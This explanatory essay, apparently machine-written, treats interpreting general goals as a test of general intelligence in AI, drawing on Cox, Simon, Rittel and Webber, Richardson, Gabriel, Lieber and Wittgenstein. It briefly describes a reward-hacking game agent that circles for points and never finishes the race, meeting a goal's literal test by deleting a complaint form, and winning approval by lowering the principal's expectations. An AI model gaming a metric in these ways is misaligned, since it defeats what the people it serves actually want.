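# Interpreting general goals in real situations as a test of general intelligence in AI

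## General goals, concrete problems and the idea of general intelligence

Goal interpretation means working out which concrete problem to solve to serve a general goal in a given situation. People do this all the time, at home and at work. Several researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine is generally intelligent only if it can do this itself, instead of relying on a person to specify the problem.

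Suppose a man wants to keep his mother safe at home. She lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. His task is fairly clear. He has to find out why she fell (a new blood pressure tablet, a loose rug, an unlit landing), deal with the cause, and make sure she can call for help if she falls again. The same goal would require different actions if she were steady on her feet but a caller claiming to work for her bank had talked her into moving money three times. The telephone by her bed, which she would need after a fall, would then be how the thief reaches her. Her son would have to stop the calls or the payments, perhaps by agreeing with her and the bank that a second person must confirm any large transfer.

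A general goal is an aim that leaves open what would fulfil it or what anyone must do to achieve it, such as "Improve the clinic". A concrete problem is a task with a starting point, permitted actions and a way to tell whether someone has solved it. Computer scientists use a slightly stricter definition. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2010), a standard textbook, defines a problem by its initial state, the actions available in each state, the result of each action, and a test for whether the goal holds. The situation is everything in the circumstances that affects which problem is worth solving, including the people, the money, the rules, the recent history and facts that nobody has noticed yet.

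The difference between general and concrete is one of degree. "Prevent another fall" is more definite than "keep her safe" but still leaves open where to look. An instruction can also lack information without being general in this sense. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on policies for controlling AI systems, gives the example of a user who asks for "the bank transfer that I emailed Alice about". The request omits the amount and the payee, but both are in an email, and whoever finds it has a concrete problem. What would keep the mother safe can't be looked up in this way.

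### Understanding, planning and carrying out

Interpreting a goal takes more than understanding the words. Anyone who reads English understands the son's sentence, and a translator could put it into Polish without knowing whether his mother falls or answers the telephone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, accordingly lists language comprehension as a separate ability from planning and problem solving.

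Planning is finding steps that lead to a given goal. In the simplest case, which the textbook page *Problem Solving as Search* describes, a program has a model of the world and a goal, and before acting it searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. A person can plan well for the wrong problem. A son who compares three quotes, books the fitter and has rails on the stairs by Friday has planned well, but he has addressed the wrong problem if his mother sends the caller another four thousand pounds on Saturday. Carrying out the steps is a separate task, and it can fail even when theplan and the choice of problem are sound, as when the fitter screws the rails into crumbling plaster.

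Cox (2020), in *The Problem with Problems*, puts the separation into notation. Let S be the possible states of the world, G the possible goals and A the available actions, and write 2^A, as Cox does, for the plans that an agent can make from those actions. Then:

- interpretation is a function β: S × G → G, which takes a state and a goal (or no goal) and returns a goal;
- planning is a function φ: S × G × 2^A → 2^A, which takes a state, a goal and a plan (possibly an empty one) and returns a plan;
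- execution applies a function γ: S × A → S, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, once for each step of the plan.

In the example, β takes the same goal with two different states and returns a different goal for each, one about the landing and the tablets and the other about calls and payments. Everything φ and γ do afterwards depends on which goal β returns.

For some sixty years, AI research has represented a problem as a starting state, a goal state and a model of which actions lead to which states. Cox objects that this leaves out what is wrong with the starting state and why reaching the goal would fix it, so a human has to supply the problem. Cox's example is a program that stacks toy blocks. When told to put block A on block B, it does so without access to any reason for doing so, and Cox calls this a mere puzzle. If the blocks are instead a house and the top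 piece is its roof, the reason is to keep the rain out. A program that represented this reason could work out for itself that an unroofed house with furniture in it is a problem.

Cox's β returns only a goal, whereas a concrete problem also needs limits on what the solver may do and a test of success. The son could end the fraud by taking away his mother's telephone, but he would presumably rule that out. The notation also specifies what goes into interpretation and what comes out, but not how to get from one to the other. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, a survey of work on programs that revise their own objectives as they run, points out that if designers could list the right goal for every situation, choosing a goal would reduce to looking it up. Designers cannot write such a list for a rich environment.

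The separation is also between kinds of work, which need not happen in that order. Suppose the son is planning to fit a fall alarm to his mother's telephone line, and while going through her bill he finds forty calls from a number he does not know. The discovery changes the problem when he is already partway through a plan. Cox's notation allows for this, since β can take an existing goal and return a different one at any point.

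### What researchers mean by general intelligence

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that could only play the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, uses AlphaGo to distinguish narrow systems, which excel at a specific task, from general ones, which would have something like human flexibility. A generally intelligent system can handle many kinds of task in many kinds of setting, including some that its makers did not prepare it for. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001.

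Beyond that rough idea, definitions differ. Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and also express this mathematically. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) presents their definition alongside François Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) counts eight notions of generality in use in machine learning, including variety of tasks, data and goals, and argues that the shared word gives a false impression of agreement. These differences make it hard to judge whether AGI has arrived. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that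 it might have arrived with its model Astra, the journalist Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions it had arrived years before, and that by others present systems still lack essential abilities.

Still, most of the definitions agree that a general intelligence should be able to achieve a variety of goals. Calderonio (2025) compares five of them in *The Start Button Problem* and finds broad agreement on this point. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) likewise treats success with multiple goals across various environments as a widely agreed mark of intelligence.

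This core does not specify who turns the goal into a problem. One system might be able to fit a rail, block a telephone number, draft a letter to a bank and do ten thousand other jobs in any house in the country, provided that someone tells it which job to do. Another might need to hear only "keep my mother safe at home" and work out the jobs itself. The definition does not distinguish between them, because both achieve goals in a wide range of environments, even though the first relies on a person to do all the interpreting.

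A defender of the definition could answer that "goals" includes general goals, so the first system fails by the definition's own standard. This is fair, but someone must then decide what counts as achieving a general goal before anyone can measure success, and in practice researchers have usually decided this in advance. AI100 notes, for example, that in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards for its actions, a human programmer usually defines the reward, and defines it for one kind of task. Burnell and colleagues describe problem solving as finding "effective solutions to domain-specific problems", which takes the problem as given.

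One definition in Calderonio's comparison does address the matter. Andrea Roli and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its goals without human intervention. That goes beyond interpreting a goal. A system might work out very well what the son's goal requires in his mother's house without having any goal of its own. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), whether general intelligence also needs goals that arise inside the system is among the most contested questions in the field.

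### Agents, and the people who instruct them

This dispute now centres on language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. By itself it produces only text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or email, and the software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. *Sapien* describes how an agent handles a request typed by a user. The harness sends the model the request and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a call to one of the tools, for example to read an email, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the record. These steps repeat until the model's output marks the task as complete.

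Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of "agent" and note that the leading companies emphasise different things. OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and its use of tools. In both accounts, the task is already given. The programmer Simon Willison prefers a shorter definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He acknowledges that this leaves work to the user, who gets good results by reducing the problem to a clear goal and a set of tools. In *Building effective agents*, Willison quotes Anthropic's engineers, who similarly wrote that an agent starts from a command or a discussion with the user, and plans and works independently "once the task is clear".

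Usually, a person picks and states the problem and the agent solves it. The best descriptions of this arrangement come from software development, where agents have been in heavy use since 2025. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed what four experienced programmers, including Willison, had written or recorded about their work with agents in 2025. All four set the purpose, constraints and success criteria before delegating anything. Agents might draft a specification or suggest alternatives, but they had no authority to decide. Four expert early adopters are hardly typical, so Ververs and colleagues also surveyed practitioners in 2026. They found that agents were far more involved than before but still fundamentally in supporting roles, and that people remained accountable.

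*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, found that developers often had a clear idea of what they wanted but still had to do the work of putting it into a form that an agent could follow. Some had the agent help. One developer would describe a feature and have the agent question him until nothing seemed missing. Another advised writing out the example "you wish worked" and letting the agent build towards it. An agent that asks such questions helps formulate the problem, though the idea for the feature came from the developer.

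A similar pattern appears in research. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a language model's developers built it with the help of agents, drawing on 769 task records from 56 participants. The agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions and spent more and more of their effort judging what was worth pursuing. This is one project, and the developers were describing their own product, but they put the issue well when they ask who "identifies worthwhile problems" in a real project.

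This does not show that agents cannot interpret goals, because people may keep the work for other reasons. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers had chosen to work without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 59% because doing the task themselves was quicker or easier. Someone who is accountable for the result also has a reason to decide what the task is. Aha also notes that a system hardly needs to reason about its own goals when a human operator is always there to direct it, but that the ability matters when the operator is away, as with an underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks.

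The division of labour does hide the ability, because when a developer and an agent produce a good program together, the success belongs to the pair. Burnell and colleagues discuss a related difficulty with the harness, the software around a model. They recommend testing the whole system, tools included, and concede that the intelligence people attribute to the model then depends on the harness, rather as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. The difficulty is greater with the person who states the problem, who may have done the hardest part before the test begins.

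One question is whether a system that cannot interpret general goals should count as generally intelligent. Nobody doubts an engineer's intelligence because the client chose where to put the bridge. But an adult who could do nothing until someone else spelled out the task would seem to most people to lack something that intelligence ordinarily includes. Measurement alone will not settle the question, because the answer depends on what "generally intelligent" means.

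Experiments can help answer the other question, which is whether present systems can identify the concrete problem behind a general goal. The answer matters even to those who, like Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, would rather stop organising research around AGI, because it determines whether the son can give a system his goal as it stands or must first work out for himself that the telephone is the problem.

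## How a general goal is turned into a problem that can be solved

Working out that the telephone is the problem is one instance of a step that computer scientists, planners and philosophers have all tried to describe. An invented example makes their accounts easier to compare. The owner of an online shop tells her manager to "get complaints down". The shop receives 400 complaints a month, 240 of them about late delivery. The manager can't act on this instruction as it stands. He needs a task specific enough to give to a courier firm or a web developer, and a way to tell in three months whether it has worked.

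### Problem spaces

Simon and Newell, in *Human Problem Solving*, describe the standard theory as it stood in 1970, after about fifteen years of writing programs for tasks that people find difficult and comparing the programs with human behaviour. They distinguish the task environment (the task as an outside observer would describe it) from the problem space (the solver's own representation of it). A problem space has the states, actions and goal test of the textbook definition of a problem, but it contains only what the solver can consider.

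Turning a goal into a solvable problem can take only a few definitions, as an old puzzle shows. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and cannibals may not outnumber missionaries on any bank where there are missionaries. Three numbers describe a state: the missionaries on the near bank, the cannibals on the near bank, and whether the boat is there (1) or not (0). The puzzle starts at (3, 3, 1) and ends at (0, 0, 0), an action is one crossing, and there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states to consider. Problems with many more states need selective search. The Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic, typically searched about fifty branches to find one of its harder proofs. Trying every possibility would have meant examining a number of cases hundreds or thousands of digits long.

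On this theory, the task environment limits which problem spaces are possible, and the problem space limits which methods the solver can use. For example, if the shop's manager represents late delivery as a transport problem, even a clever search among courier firms will not find a solution that involves changing the website.

The same researchers' General Problem Solver was meant to work across subjects. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what the program needed before it could start: a description of the solution or a test for it, a vocabulary for describing states, a set of actions and the conditions for using each, a set of differences it could detect between states, and a table matching each difference to actions that reduce it. The program compared the present state with the goal, found a difference, looked up an action in the table and tried it. For the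 shop, the difference would be "too many complaints", but the manager does not yet know which action to put next to it in the table. *It Requires More Than Intelligence to Solve Consequential World Problems* (Funke, 2021), an opinion piece by a psychologist who studies problem solving, concludes that the program was a special problem solver, able to deal only with well-defined problems.

### How an ill-structured problem gains structure

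Simon thought that machines of this kind could go further. He doubted that anyone could formally define a well-structured problem, and instead collected six requirements that people had proposed:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one problem space can represent the starting state, the goal state and every state that the solver may reach or consider.
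3. The space can represent the permitted moves, and also moves that the solver might consider without knowing whether they are permitted.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the solver's representation of actions and their effects matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
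6. All of this holds in practice, with feasible amounts of computation and search.

A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these requirements, and that depends partly on the power of the solver. The goal "get complaints down" does not fully meet the first requirement. Anyone can count complaints, but deleting the complaint form from the website would pass a test based only on the count.

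Few problems meet all six criteria. Even proving a theorem in formal logic, which looks like the purest case, can draw on knowledge from outside the original problem space, because a solver may get the proof from an analogy with an earlier one. In chess there is a best move in principle, but nobody can compute it, so a program maximises an approximate score and then has to deal with whatever the opponent does. Simon describes chess as well structured over a single move but ill structured over a whole game. He even suggests that the world contains only ill-structured problems, some of which people have formalised for a solver.

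Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 to get a realistic figure. At this point there is no test for whether a design is right. But "house" makes the architect think of a floor plan and a structure, "structure" of support, roofing, sheathing and utilities, and "utilities" of plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect reaches the heating, the requirement is to keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a problem an engineer can solve by calculation. Simon proposes that a machine could work in the same way by alternating between two processes. One solves the current well-structured problem, and the other uses features of the work so far to retrieve from memory new requirements, subgoals and alternatives, which change the problem.

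The shop's manager could begin by sorting the complaints by cause. He finds that 240 are about late delivery and remembers that the shop promises delivery in two days on its website, so he asks how long parcels really take. Each answer leads him to the next question, and none of these questions was in the instruction.

Simon acknowledges that working piece by piece has drawbacks. The architect may satisfy a requirement early on and violate it later without noticing, and some requirements never come to mind. The order of work also affects the result, since an architect who draws the façade first will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Large organisations try to control these problems by consulting specialists. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments added requirements for guns,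 engines, torpedoes and boats until the requirements conflicted and a conference had to agree on compromises.

Simon concludes that artificial intelligence can handle ill-structured problems with the kinds of process it already has, given a much larger memory and better ways of using it. His evidence is an analysis of how such work proceeds, supported by a few early programs. One, which he built with John Hayes, turned written instructions for fairly simple problems into input for a solver like the General Problem Solver, but no program had designed a house. When the battleship was designed, the Sea Lords set the speed, range and armour they wanted before the departments began, and people round a table decided which requirement would give way. Simon's proposed machine has no equivalent of these people, and retrieving two conflicting requirements from memory does not settle which matters more.

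Critics had alleged that the real thinking in problem solving happens while someone is giving a problem its structure. Simon and Newell replied that only the first of a series of similar tasks would then be a problem for anyone, because the rest would reuse the same structure. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing difficult remains once a problem has a structure, but it does not show that the first task was easy. Simon himself grants that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving it.

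### Wicked problems

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber, calls the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning that they resist the methods that work on a chess position or an equation. It lists ten properties of wicked problems, and the most relevant to interpreting goals is that they have no definitive formulation. Someone who sets out to reduce poverty has to say what poverty consists in and where it comes from, and the answer largely determines the solution. If the cause is a weak regional economy, the remedy is investment, and if it is a lack of skills, the remedy is training. Street crime may likewise come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and each explanation points to a policy.

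The same thing happens on a small scale in the shop, where the same 240 complaints can be described as "our parcels are too slow" or "our promises are too optimistic." The first description leads to a faster courier, and the second to a later delivery date on the website. A manager who starts with the first has ruled out the cheaper remedy before comparing any costs.

Rittel and Webber add that planners never know when their work on a wicked problem is complete, that its solutions are better or worse instead of true or false, and that every serious attempt has lasting consequences. A city, for example, cannot build a motorway as a trial and then take it away. These properties are weaker in a shop, which has one owner and can reverse a change to its website, so not every general goal should be treated as wicked. Most of what Simon's architect lacks is information and requirements that he can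 find, whereas people who disagree about poverty may have the same information and still describe the problem differently because they value different things. Many ordinary goals involve both missing information and differing values.

Funke lists features of complex problems that help explain why just getting information is often hard. These problems involve many variables that affect one another, some important information is missing or hidden, the situation changes while the solver is thinking, and there are several goals to pursue at once. A standard way to learn how a system works is to vary one thing at a time, but Funke points out that an employee can't vary the boss's mood to find out whether it affects the tasks she hands out. The manager can run this kind of test by showing new delivery dates to half of the shop's visitors and comparing the two groups.

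Psychologists have tried to find out whether handling such problems takes an ability that intelligence tests miss. According to Funke, early studies with simulated environments found no correlation between success and intelligence test scores, though a later analysis suggested that the researchers had compared measures of different breadth. In more recent work with much simpler systems, scores explained about 10% of the variation in school grades beyond what intelligence tests explained. Funke questions whether those simple systems measure the right thing. The evidence gives some reason to think that a person can be good at solving set problems and less good at managing an unclear situation, but it does not establish how separate the two abilities are.

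### Choosing a means and specifying an end

Philosophers have studied the same step as part of practical reasoning, and they distinguish two operations that the accounts above tend to treat as one. Choosing a means is deciding how to bring something about, while specifying an end is deciding what would count as achieving it. "Which courier is quickest to Leeds?" is a question about means. "Does the owner want parcels to come sooner, or does she want customers to stop being misled?" is a question about the end, and comparing delivery times won't settle it.

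Aristotle seems to allow only the first operation. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he writes that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. This view fits a program that receives a goal and searches for a plan. In *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that people do deliberate about ends. He reasoned that the available means have drawbacks and side effects that affect other things a person cares about, so anyone who weighs means seriously is also weighing ends.

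David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975–76), defended a different reading of Aristotle, in which the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers anything "towards the end", including what the end consists in. If someone who wants an enjoyable evening decides on the theatre, seeing the play is what the enjoyable evening consists in, rather than a cause of it. On Wiggins's account, a person often starts with only a vague description of what he wants, and his difficulty is to find something that would really satisfy the description and that he could bring about. He can then look for means. If every means is too expensive or objectionable, he goes back and looks for a better specification of what he wants.

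The two operations are therefore distinct, but they do not happen in a fixed order. Evidence can show whether a courier would shorten delivery times. It can also show that most customers who complain about lateness had planned to be at home on the promised day, which helps clarify what they are complaining about. But the evidence does not by itself determine whether the shop should care more about delivering quickly or about delivering when it promised.

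Henry Richardson set out what makes one norm or end a specification of another in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), and developed the account in his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Put simply, the more definite version has to meet three conditions:

- Anything that satisfies the definite version, read strictly, also satisfies the general one.
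- The definite version adds content, by saying what, where, when, why, how, by whom or for whom.
- The added content is relevant to the general version.

If the general goal is to reduce complaints, "reduce complaints by delivering parcels on the promised day" qualifies as a specific version of it, provided that complaints do fall. "Shorten telephone waits" would not qualify if it had no effect on complaints. A version that covered only customers whose surnames begin with M would not qualify either, because that restriction has nothing to do with why anyone wants fewer complaints.

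A specification can meet these conditions and still be bad. Taken literally, "get complaints down by deleting the complaint form" reduces the number of complaints and adds a relevant clause about how. Richardson's further standard is coherence. A rational specification fits with the person's other commitments, ideally so that they support one another, and the person can accept it on reflection. The owner presumably wants fewer complaints because she wants customers to come back and staff to spend less of the morning apologising, and deleting the form serves neither aim. To recognise this, the manager needs to know more about the owner than her instruction. Coherence will not always single out one answer, because two specifications may fit her commitments equally well. It is also only one of the standards people use to tell a right reading of a goal from a wrong one.

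### Programs that form and revise goals

Most planning programs have their goals set from outside. Research on goal reasoning tries to have the program do part of the work of setting them. Cox defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, rather than as a starting state and a goal, which Cox considers only a puzzle. A falling house price is a problem for the owner even if she has no plan to sell, because it restricts what she could decide to do later.

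His notation shows what he thinks a program would need. The classical problem is P = (Σ, s₀, g), for the model of actions, the starting state and the goal. Cox's version is

P_c = (s_c, s_e, B_k, H_c, χ, g′),

where s_c is the state that the program observes, s_e the state that it expected, B_k its background knowledge, H_c a history of its earlier goals, plans and actions, χ an explanation of why the situation is a problem, and g′ a new goal that would solve it. The challenge he sets the field is to build a program that starts with only the first four and works out χ and g′ for itself, along with a plan.

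Cox demonstrates part of this with a simulated underwater vehicle that clears mines from a harbour. The designers give the program goals to clear two areas. On the way to the first area, it detects an unexpected mine, infers that an enemy ship may have laid it, and finds that it lies outside the shipping lane. The program adopts the goal of avoiding the mine. Between the two areas, it detects another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane, and adopts the goal of clearing it. The goals differ because the two mines have different consequences for shipping.

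This is a real but small case of goal interpretation, because the designers had already supplied the starting goals, the position of the lane, a stock pattern for explaining mines, and the principle that a mine matters when it endangers friendly ships. A comparable program for the shop would need an expected level of complaints and a reason why complaints matter. Cox does not claim to have solved problem recognition, and he reports that true problems are hard to separate from minor discrepancies in a changing environment. He also discusses related work by Mark Roberts and colleagues, which divides a goal's life into stages such as formulation, selection, monitoring and repair, but still represents the problem itself in the classical way.

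Prudkov (2025), in *On the construction of artificial general intelligence*, objects to the order in which most designs set goals and means. If a program first fixes an arbitrary goal and then searches for a means, the number of options explodes. If its designers fix goals and means together in advance, as they do when they train a system to optimise a set criterion, it can't adapt to arbitrary situations. Prudkov proposes that people instead construct a goal and a means together, unconsciously, in whatever way takes the least effort. For example, a hungry woman thinks of a few grocery shops, along with routes and prices, and chooses among them without listing every possible way of getting food. She may not think of the cheapest shop in town.

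Prudkov's proposal counts the effort of arriving at a combination of goal and means, and a combination that comes easily to mind may be laborious to carry out. The proposal therefore plausibly describes how a manager might think of a faster courier as soon as he hears the word "late". It is a weaker account of how he ought to interpret the goal, and Prudkov accepts that choosing the combination that takes the least effort to construct can produce wrong answers.

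For a machine, Prudkov suggests a neural network that changes its own structure. It would keep these changes and the interactions among its elements as small as possible while maintaining a minimum level of coherence. He admits that these quantities are not trivial to define satisfactorily. His working model uses an environment far simpler than a shop. An artificial organism moves in a field of coloured objects that draw it in several directions at once, and it can escape when it can change its structure. Even in the full design, people would supply the senses, rewards and thresholds, and a human tutor would choose the situations, judge the agent's responses and correct its actions. It remains largely unclear how such an agent would take up a goal that someone else had put into words.

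Pfister (2025), in *A Representationalist, Functionalist and Naturalistic Conception of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to create new skills for achieving goals under previously unknown conditions. In his account, a general system would interpret its world by forming internal states that depend on states of the world and building from them a model that it can use for prediction. An internal state gets its meaning from its function in reaching a goal. In a water flea, for example, one signal depends on green light, which indicates food, and the flea swims towards it. Another depends on ultraviolet light, which is harmful, and the flea swims away. Pfister therefore judges a model by how well it serves the agent's goals, not by whether it depicts the world truly.

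On this view, the meaning of the line "arrived Thursday" in the shop's records depends on the goal. It is evidence about the courier if the goal is speed, and about the website if the goal is to keep promises. Pfister's account explains well why a goal affects how an agent interprets a situation. It offers less guidance on how an agent should handle an unclear goal, because judging whether a model serves a goal requires first deciding what would count as achieving it.

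Pfister leaves the goals to the system's human creators and allows goals as general as developing scientific theories. He argues that the creators also have to build in assumptions, citing the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged across all possible optimisation problems. An algorithm can do better than others only on some subset of problems, and only if it builds in something about that subset, such as the assumption that the world has certain regularities. The more a designer assumes, the better the system performs where the assumptions hold and the worse it performs elsewhere. No system could therefore interpret every possible world without prior assumptions, but this does not rule out general intelligence in a world with regularities. Others go further and argue that no algorithm can find what is relevant in an open situation. The cognitive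 scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that even current models rely on people to structure their problems.

### The shop's options

Suppose the manager has reached three proposals. The figures are invented, the money is in pounds a month, and the effects are his best estimates.

| Proposal | Cost | Complaints prevented | Complaints left | Cost per complaint prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster courier | 9,000 | 120 (half of 240) | 280 | 75 |
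| Honest delivery dates | 1,000, plus any profit on lost sales | 144 (60% of 240) | 256 | About 7, before lost sales |
| Delete the complaint form | Almost nothing | None, though the shop records none | 400 grievances without a record | Not applicable |

Deleting the form satisfies the literal wording of the goal but helps nobody, because customers' parcels still arrive late and the shop no longer finds out.

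Of the other two options, honest dates look better on cost and effect, but they may drive away customers who want a parcel by Friday. The courier costs 8,000 more a month. If the shop makes 20 on each order, honest dates lose their financial advantage once they drive away 8,000 ÷ 20 = 400 orders a month, which is 4% for a shop with 10,000 orders. Nobody can deduce from the instruction whether orders would fall by 1% or 6%, but a month's trial on half of the visitors would give the manager a fair idea.

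He could also do both. Honest dates would leave 96 delivery complaints, and if the courier still halved those, it would prevent 48, at a cost of 187.50 each. This estimate holds only if the two measures do not interfere with each other. They well might, since customers who expect a parcel on Thursday may not complain less when it comes on Wednesday.

Other facts could change the problem altogether. The manager might discover that most of the late parcels sat in the shop's own warehouse over the weekend. A faster courier would then be the wrong solution, and the concrete problem would become how to dispatch Saturday's orders on Saturday. He would have to restate the problem partway through solving it, as Simon's architect and Wiggins's deliberator do.

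Even complete facts would not settle what the manager should do. The owner may think that a sale she gets by promising an impossible date is not worth having, whatever it earns. She may sell birthday presents, so that arriving in time matters more to her customers than an accurate warning that the parcel will be late. Counting complaints also gives them all equal weight. If one of the 160 that are not about delivery is about a heater that caught fire, it deserves attention before the other 399. The right decision depends partly on the sales figures, the weekend in the warehouse, the worth of an honest promise and the seriousness of a fire, none of which is stated in the goal "get complaints down".

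To turn a general goal into a problem that someone can solve, a person or a machine needs:

- knowledge of the situation, including facts that the person who set the goal did not mention and may not have;
- candidate problems, drawn up before one description of the trouble has excluded the others;
- a judgement of what matters, so as to decide what would count as success and which requirement should give way when two conflict;
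- readiness to restate the problem when the work turns up something that the first statement left out.

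## What makes one interpretation of a goal better than another

The manager who deletes the complaint form has followed the wording of his instruction but still got it wrong. To mark a machine down for the same kind of mistake, an examiner needs a standard of correctness. There are at least four candidates: the literal words, what the speaker had in mind, what the speaker would endorse after seeing the result, and what actually serves the speaker's interests. The four usually agree, so people rarely have to choose between them.

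In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel compares a similar list of things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, the preferences a person's behaviour reveals, the preferences that person would have if informed and rational, and well-being. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of work on making AI systems act on human values, found that the literature blurs such distinctions by using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

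Two old examples help to separate the standards. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, one person asks another to show the children a game. The second teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. In *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839), the jurist Francis Lieber's book on interpreting laws and other texts, a housekeeper hands a servant some money and says "fetch some soupmeat".

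Lieber lists eight things the servant has to understand without being told. He should go now, or as soon as his other work allows. The money is for the meat and is not a present. He should buy the kind of meat that this household uses for soup, get the best he can for a fair price, and go to the usual butcher or a convenient stall. He should return the change, bring the meat home without adding anything harmful to it, and remember that it is for the family, not himself.

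### Four standards of correctness

The dice game and the servant who comes back next Tuesday with a lump of gristle and no change both satisfy the literal words of their instructions. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI systems should not follow instructions this literally. One of his examples is a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

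Lieber thought that fuller instructions could not remove all doubt, because each of the eight specifications would need others to explain it, for example to say what price is fair or which stalls are convenient. He mentions nursery stories about a pedant so anxious to be clear that he never manages to ask for anything, and starves. An editor's note in the 1880 edition describes a real case, in which a steamer's boiler exploded on the Thames in June 1838 and killed a fireman. The coroner's jury recorded many details, including that the boiler contained water and was part of a steam engine attached to the boat. A court still found the record defective, because it did not state when the boiler had exploded or when the man had died.

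Wittgenstein points out that an inexact instruction such as "Stand roughly there" is often exactly what people need, and that a clever enough interpreter can make any action agree with any rule. In his view, people can follow a signpost only because there is a custom of using signposts. Even the literal meaning of "game" therefore depends on how people usually use the word, so a hearer who ignores custom can't rely on the literal meaning instead.

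Lieber judged an interpretation by what the speaker intended to convey, however badly he expressed it. But it is hard to decide what an intention includes. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of the dice game and excluded it when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, just as the housekeeper had not pictured the servant tampering with the meat. If an intention includes only what the speakers actually thought of, neither the dice game nor the tampering would conflict with their orders.

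Another passage in the same book suggests a better account. A teacher orders a pupil to keep adding two, and later claims to have known all along that 1,002 should follow 1,000. The teacher need not have thought of that step, because the claim means something like "if someone had asked me, I would have answered 1,002". In the same way, the man who wanted the children to learn a game would have refused if someone had suggested gambling, which is enough to say he did not mean gambling.

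What someone would have answered beforehand depends on what they knew at the time. Suppose the servant knows that tonight's guest eats no meat, but the housekeeper doesn't know this. If he had asked her in the morning, she would have confirmed the order for beef. At dinner, seeing the guest's full bowl, she would wish he had told her. Gabriel points out more generally that an intention can be clear and still be misinformed.

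A better guide in this case is whether the speaker would endorse the result after seeing it, which also allows good ideas that the speaker never had, such as a treasure hunt in the garden. But approval after the event depends partly on luck. If the beef looks sound but turns out to be bad inside, the housekeeper will be sorry that he bought it, although he understood her perfectly. The speaker can also approve out of ignorance, as when a father sees four cheerful children and doesn't know that the eldest has won the others' pocket money.

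A hearer can even obtain approval by changing the person who gives it. The shop's manager might persuade the owner to expect so little that she stops minding the complaints. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept having little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive, and notes that someone can click a link without benefiting from it.

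*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so an AI should use preferences as evidence of those and not as the target itself. The paper also distinguishes finding something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. For example, a housekeeper may think shin of beef is the best meat for soup and still want something else tonight.

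The remaining standard is the speaker's interests. If the housekeeper's doctor has told her to give up meat, a servant who brings home lentils may be doing her good, but he has not carried out her order, and what she eats is her decision. Gabriel sees advantages in well-being as a goal for AI because people agree fairly widely on its core elements and a system that promoted it would not help anyone harm themselves. But he treats it as a limit on what AI may do and considers it an incomplete account of what AI should do. In Wittgenstein's example, the interests most at stake are those of the children, who gave no instruction. Interests often affect whether someone should carry out an instruction, which is a separate question from what the instruction means.

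| What the hearer does | Fits the words | Speaker would have agreed beforehand | Speaker would endorse it afterwards | Serves the speaker's interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches the children to gamble | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buys beef, knowing that the guest eats no meat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Buys good-looking beef that is bad inside | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brings lentils because of the doctor's advice | No | No | Probably not | Yes |

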